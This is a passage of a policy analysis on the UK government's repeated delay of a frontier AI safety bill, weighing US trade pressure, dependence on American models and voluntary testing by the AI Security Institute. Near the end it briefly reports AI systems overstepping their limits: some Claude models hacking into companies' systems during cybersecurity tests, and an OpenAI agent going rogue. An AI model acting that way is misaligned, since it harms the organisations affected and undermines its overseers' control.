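The government's refusal to scrap the tax under threat of a 100% tariff shows that it was not giving Washington everything it asked for, but is weak evidence of how it would treat the AI bill, because putting off a new law is easier than abolishing an existing one. Scrapping the tax would have cost the Treasury almost £1 billion a year and looked like a public surrender. To delay the bill, ministers only had to leave it out of the timetable, and they never had to admit to making a concession.

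*Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’* (Armstrong, 2026) reports a claim that Burnham later dropped a planned "warehouse tax" because he feared a trade war with Trump. Days before Burnham took office as prime minister, British diplomats also tried to reassure Trump's officials that he would not target American technology firms (PoliticsHome, *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy*, 2026). These reports concern a different prime minister, so they are weak evidence about Starmer's motives in early 2025, but they make it more plausible that British governments consider Washington's reaction before they announce a measure.

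### Constraint or opportunity

In *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*, lawyers at Pinsent Masons said the technology deal could influence how British law and regulation developed over the coming years. Kirkwood is more worried. She asks whether Britain will give up its powers to regulate digital companies in return for closer ties, and doubts it has much to gain. Her examples are mainly the tax and online safety, where Washington has made open demands. For the AI bill, the concern depends on the link to the trade talks, because the memorandum itself leaves Parliament free to legislate.

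Supporters of the deal pointed to investment. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) expected American money to bring growth but also raised the question of sovereignty. ITPro called the partnership "strikingly unequal" in America's favour but saw significant benefits for British business.

Kyle still treated the deal as a model in June 2026, when he told a conference in Brussels that Britain and the EU should explore a similar partnership, as Martuscelli (2026) reported in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*. The EU's AI law is far stricter than anything Labour proposed, so Kyle apparently did not think such a partnership required both sides to regulate AI in the same way.

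### Partial revival in 2026

In January 2026 an MP or peer asked DSIT whether the technology deal was suspended. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, avoided the word "suspended" but said that Britain looked forward to "resuming work", which implied that work had stopped (Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026)).

Some of the work restarted in February. Officials had begun discussing civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Christy of Reuters. BritishAmerican Business' *UK US Economic Prosperity Deal One Year Progress Review* found that most parts of the deal had been on hold for months, with only limited new activity on nuclear energy.

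In September the two countries announced agreements on fusion, including a supercomputing partnership that uses AI for fusion research. The British announcement, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026), does not mention the Tech Prosperity Deal. The two defence ministries were also setting up a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). So cooperation on AI continued in specific fields, regardless of the memorandum's status. In late October Kirkwood still described the deal's revival as partial and the talks on the digital tax and online safety as stalled. None of these accounts reports any new work on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks".

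## No bill in 2026, and new reasons for waiting

In September 2025 Starmer moved Kyle to the business department and gave DSIT to Liz Kendall, previously the work and pensions secretary. Over the next six months, ministers stopped promising a bill on frontier AI. American policy then shifted in 2026 towards examining models before release, which weakened one argument against a British law. By December a minister was making a different argument, that Britain might lose its access to the models if it passed a testing law.

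### Kendall's case-by-case approach

In April 2025 Vallance promised a consultation by the end of the year. On 17 November Lord Holmes, a Conservative, asked when the government would publish it and introduce the bill. Baroness Lloyd, a minister in both DSIT and the business department, said she could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill", but offered to keep Parliament informed about "any consultations", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

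Lloyd gave domestic reasons for waiting. She said that existing regulators already covered AI and that it was too early to decide on legislation while ministers were still holding the copyright talks they had promised during the dispute over the data bill. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones said that failing to legislate after those talks would show the influence of big technology companies on the government.

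Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, pointed out that Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland had launched their own language models to depend less on America and China, and asked Lloyd whether Britain should do the same. She replied that the priority was "to secure UK access to the best models", partly through partnerships. She did not connect this with the bill, but a government that relies on foreign models has more to lose from a quarrel with the companies that make them.

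Kendall went further before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December, exactly a year after Kyle had told it that a voluntary code was not enough. When Onwurah asked whether there would be an AI bill, "yes or no", Kendall said she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill" (*Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). "That sounds like a no," Onwurah said. Hersey (2025) reported in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* that Kendall did not expect an overarching bill in the session due to start in mid-2026.

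Kendall could reject a large bill without explaining what had happened to the small one that Labour had first promised.

On 3 March 2026, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who had been a DSIT minister under Kyle, asked whether AISI would get a statutory footing and, if not, how it could stop a really dangerous model from spreading. Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior civil servant, told the Science and Technology Committee that AISI relied on collaboration with the companies, which had strengthened their safeguards in response to its findings. He did not describe any power to stop a release. Jones asked whether the plan was to act case by case instead of creating an overall statutory responsibility, and Kendall answered "Yes."

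Her main example was Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had produced sexualised images of people. Kendall said the government had backed Ofcom, the communications regulator, to use its full powers under the Online Safety Act, including fines of up to 10% of relevant worldwide revenue and measures to make the service unavailable in Britain. She said Grok "did change". So ministers were prepared to confront an American AI company when it broke an existing law and the harm was obvious. It would have been harder for them to hold up a product before it had hurt anyone, as the AI bill would have required.

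Lord Duncan then asked what Britain would do "if the US as a whole simply said no" and moved away from the British market, since Britain had no equivalent products. Kendall said she did not believe in "a blanket approach" and wanted companies to follow the law. She did not say what the government would do if they left.

### The King's Speech of May 2026

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. When peers pressed for AI regulation on 4 June, the government pointed instead to its regulating for growth bill, which would create "cross-economy sandboxing powers" (Hansard, 2026). In a sandbox, a regulator adjusts some of its rules so that a company can try out a new product in a controlled trial. Companies apply to do things that the normal rules make difficult, whereas the tests in Labour's original plan were meant to find dangers that might justify holding a model back. When a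 peer asked about AI legislation on 16 July, ministers again cited the growth bill, alongside AISI's work (Hansard, 2026).

A week after the speech, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She added that "even Steve Bannon", Trump's former chief strategist, now wanted compulsory vetting, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal and mentioned "ongoing conversations on further policy", according to Westminster Brief. Kyle had made a similar argument two years earlier, when he complained that Britain was falling behind Biden's America on AI safety.

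### American policy changes again

There were other signs of change besides Bannon. On 7 May, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet and xAI had agreed to give American officials early access to new models for national security testing. She wrote that the White House had "dropped its light-touch approach" and was exploring ways to set standards. The testing agreements were voluntary, like the British ones.

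In early June, Trump issued an executive order on frontier models. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, told the Lords on 4 June that the order was "compelling new AI frontier models to be submitted for review", according to Hansard (2026). She took the order as a sign that general regulation of AI would come to Britain too, sooner or later.

"Compelling" may be too strong. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on private companies only if an existing law allows it. Biden's order had relied on the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. Trump's order could have used a similar power, but later events suggest that he had not created a general duty to submit models. On 29 September he and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord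 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Trump would have had less reason to negotiate voluntary commitments if he had already made outside review compulsory. In November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

The change still affected what Britain would have to do to align with the US. In February 2025, a British law on testing would have moved British policy away from American policy. By the summer of 2026, American officials were examining models before release. If their review was compulsory, a British testing law would have brought the two countries' policies closer, but if it was voluntary, Britain's existing system already matched it and a law would have gone further than the US had.

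Even if the US had made its own system compulsory, it might not have approved of a British one. The Trump administration could want its own agencies to inspect frontier models and still object to a foreign government delaying an American product. Trump addressed his November remark to foreign leaders several weeks after he had accepted outside auditors at home.

### Access becomes a government matter

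In the same months, the United States began to limit foreign access to some models. Peers brought up these limits in the Lords on 23 June. On 8 July Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, told Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". The committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), shows that Narayan did not dispute this.

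Earlier worries about American retaliation had concerned tariffs and trade talks. If the US government could also decide when British users received a new model, it could use access to AI itself to put pressure on Britain, which had no model of its own to use instead. Lord Drayson, a former Labour science minister, had told Kendall in March of a growing concern that Britain's dependence on American technology was making it a "vassal state" of the United States.

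Byrne asked Narayan how Britain could reduce the risk. Narayan said that a sovereign country needed access to the "core inputs" of AI and the ability to shape the technology according to its values. He said Britain would first secure enough of what it could not make, such as the 100,000 advanced chips he said he had negotiated for. It would then find more suppliers and build its own products where it was strong, such as drug discovery and chips for running AI models. It would not spend large sums of public money on a frontier language model. He expected this approach to give Britain much more leverage within five years.

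That timetable is a problem for anyone who wants a frontier AI law soon. Requiring companies to test their models is one way a country can shape AI according to its values, but by Narayan's account Britain was still building the leverage it needed to insist on such requirements.

### Starmer's late plan

On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that Starmer's ministers had begun work on compulsory testing before Burnham replaced him in July. If the report is right, the omission from the May King's Speech did not mean that Starmer's government had abandoned the idea for good.

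Public statements do not show whether this work began before or after Trump's June order. If it began afterwards, that would suggest that ministers felt freer to proceed once the US had acted. An earlier start would point to other causes, such as the Grok scandal or the models' growing abilities. In March Kendall had confirmed that she did not plan a general statutory system. The "ongoing conversations" that the minister mentioned to Dodds in May could have included compulsory testing, but the phrase is too vague to tell. If the work began only after the order, Starmer's ministers had only weeks to do it.

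The order also doesn't clearly mark when American policy changed. American companies had agreed to early testing by May, and Olson was already describing a change of approach in the White House. British officials could have noticed that change and started work before Trump signed the order.

### Burnham's ministers consider narrower powers

Burnham promoted Narayan to the cabinet, and soon afterwards Narayan told Reuters that the government would look at regulation if it became the right way to ensure that companies tested models before release. Anthropic had just disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and days earlier OpenAI had revealed that one of its AI agents had gone rogue. Narayan said the priority was public safety and that people should not be "obsessing only with the mechanism".

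In the same interview he called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it, according to ITPro. He may therefore be reluctant to risk losing that access, even if he is open to a law in principle.

Critics thought the access was worth less than it seemed if AISI could not act on what it found. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. The institute praised AISI's technical ability but said that its dependence on voluntary cooperation left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Jones had pointed out the same gap in March.

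In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Figueiredo (2026) reported that the government said this was not the "right approach" but left open narrower measures on national security. A month later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as presenting itself as a leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Similar indecision had slowed the original bill, and American influence isn't needed to explain it.

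That October an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, dealt with powers over AI companies. In November a Commons committee report, *Guardrails for growth*, called for an AI safety bill. In December the business secretary rejected compulsory testing of all frontier models, so the government does not seem to have regarded the amendment, whatever it added, as a step towards such testing.

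### Reynolds's argument

Jonathan Reynolds, business secretary under Burnham, told the BBC on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no country could pass such a law alone. The difficulty, he said, would come if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

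He was speaking after a week of official warnings about AI. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm, and Burnham had told MPs a week earlier that AI had reached a tipping point. Reynolds could agree with Metreweli that testing is valuable and still prefer companies to do it voluntarily.

In February 2025 Vallance had argued that purely national rules would achieve little, whereas Reynolds was saying that a British law could be worse for the country than having no law.

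Reynolds was worried that people in Britain might not be able to use the best models. This differs from the two worries in the Guardian's original report, offending Washington and losing investment. A company could refuse to supply its models even if Trump had no objection to the law and the company had never planned to invest in Britain.

The worries overlap in practice, because after the delays of June and July ministers had reason to think that access depended partly on the American government. Staying on good terms with Washington was one way to protect that access. Reynolds described much of the AI race as a contest between the United States and China, which leaves Britain as a customer of one side.

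The Guardian reported that officials also had a more specific fear, that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. AISI had found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. If companies stopped sharing models before release, Britain would learn about such abilities later, and a law intended to guarantee testing could reduce it. The risk is plausible because companies currently cooperate by choice, and they might share less with a body that could use the results to block their products.

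But Reynolds's argument was about what might happen, and the strongest British precedent is evidence against it. According to Kendall, Grok changed after ministers backed Ofcom to fine it or make it unavailable, and the company did not leave. The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and American companies still sell their models in the EU, although it is a much larger market to give up than the UK.

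Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Such a law could make testing a condition of sale, so a company that refused to cooperate with AISI would lose its British customers. This would put the most pressure on companies that earn a lot in Britain. It would not help if Washington withheld the model, since no British law can oblige the American government to let a company export it.
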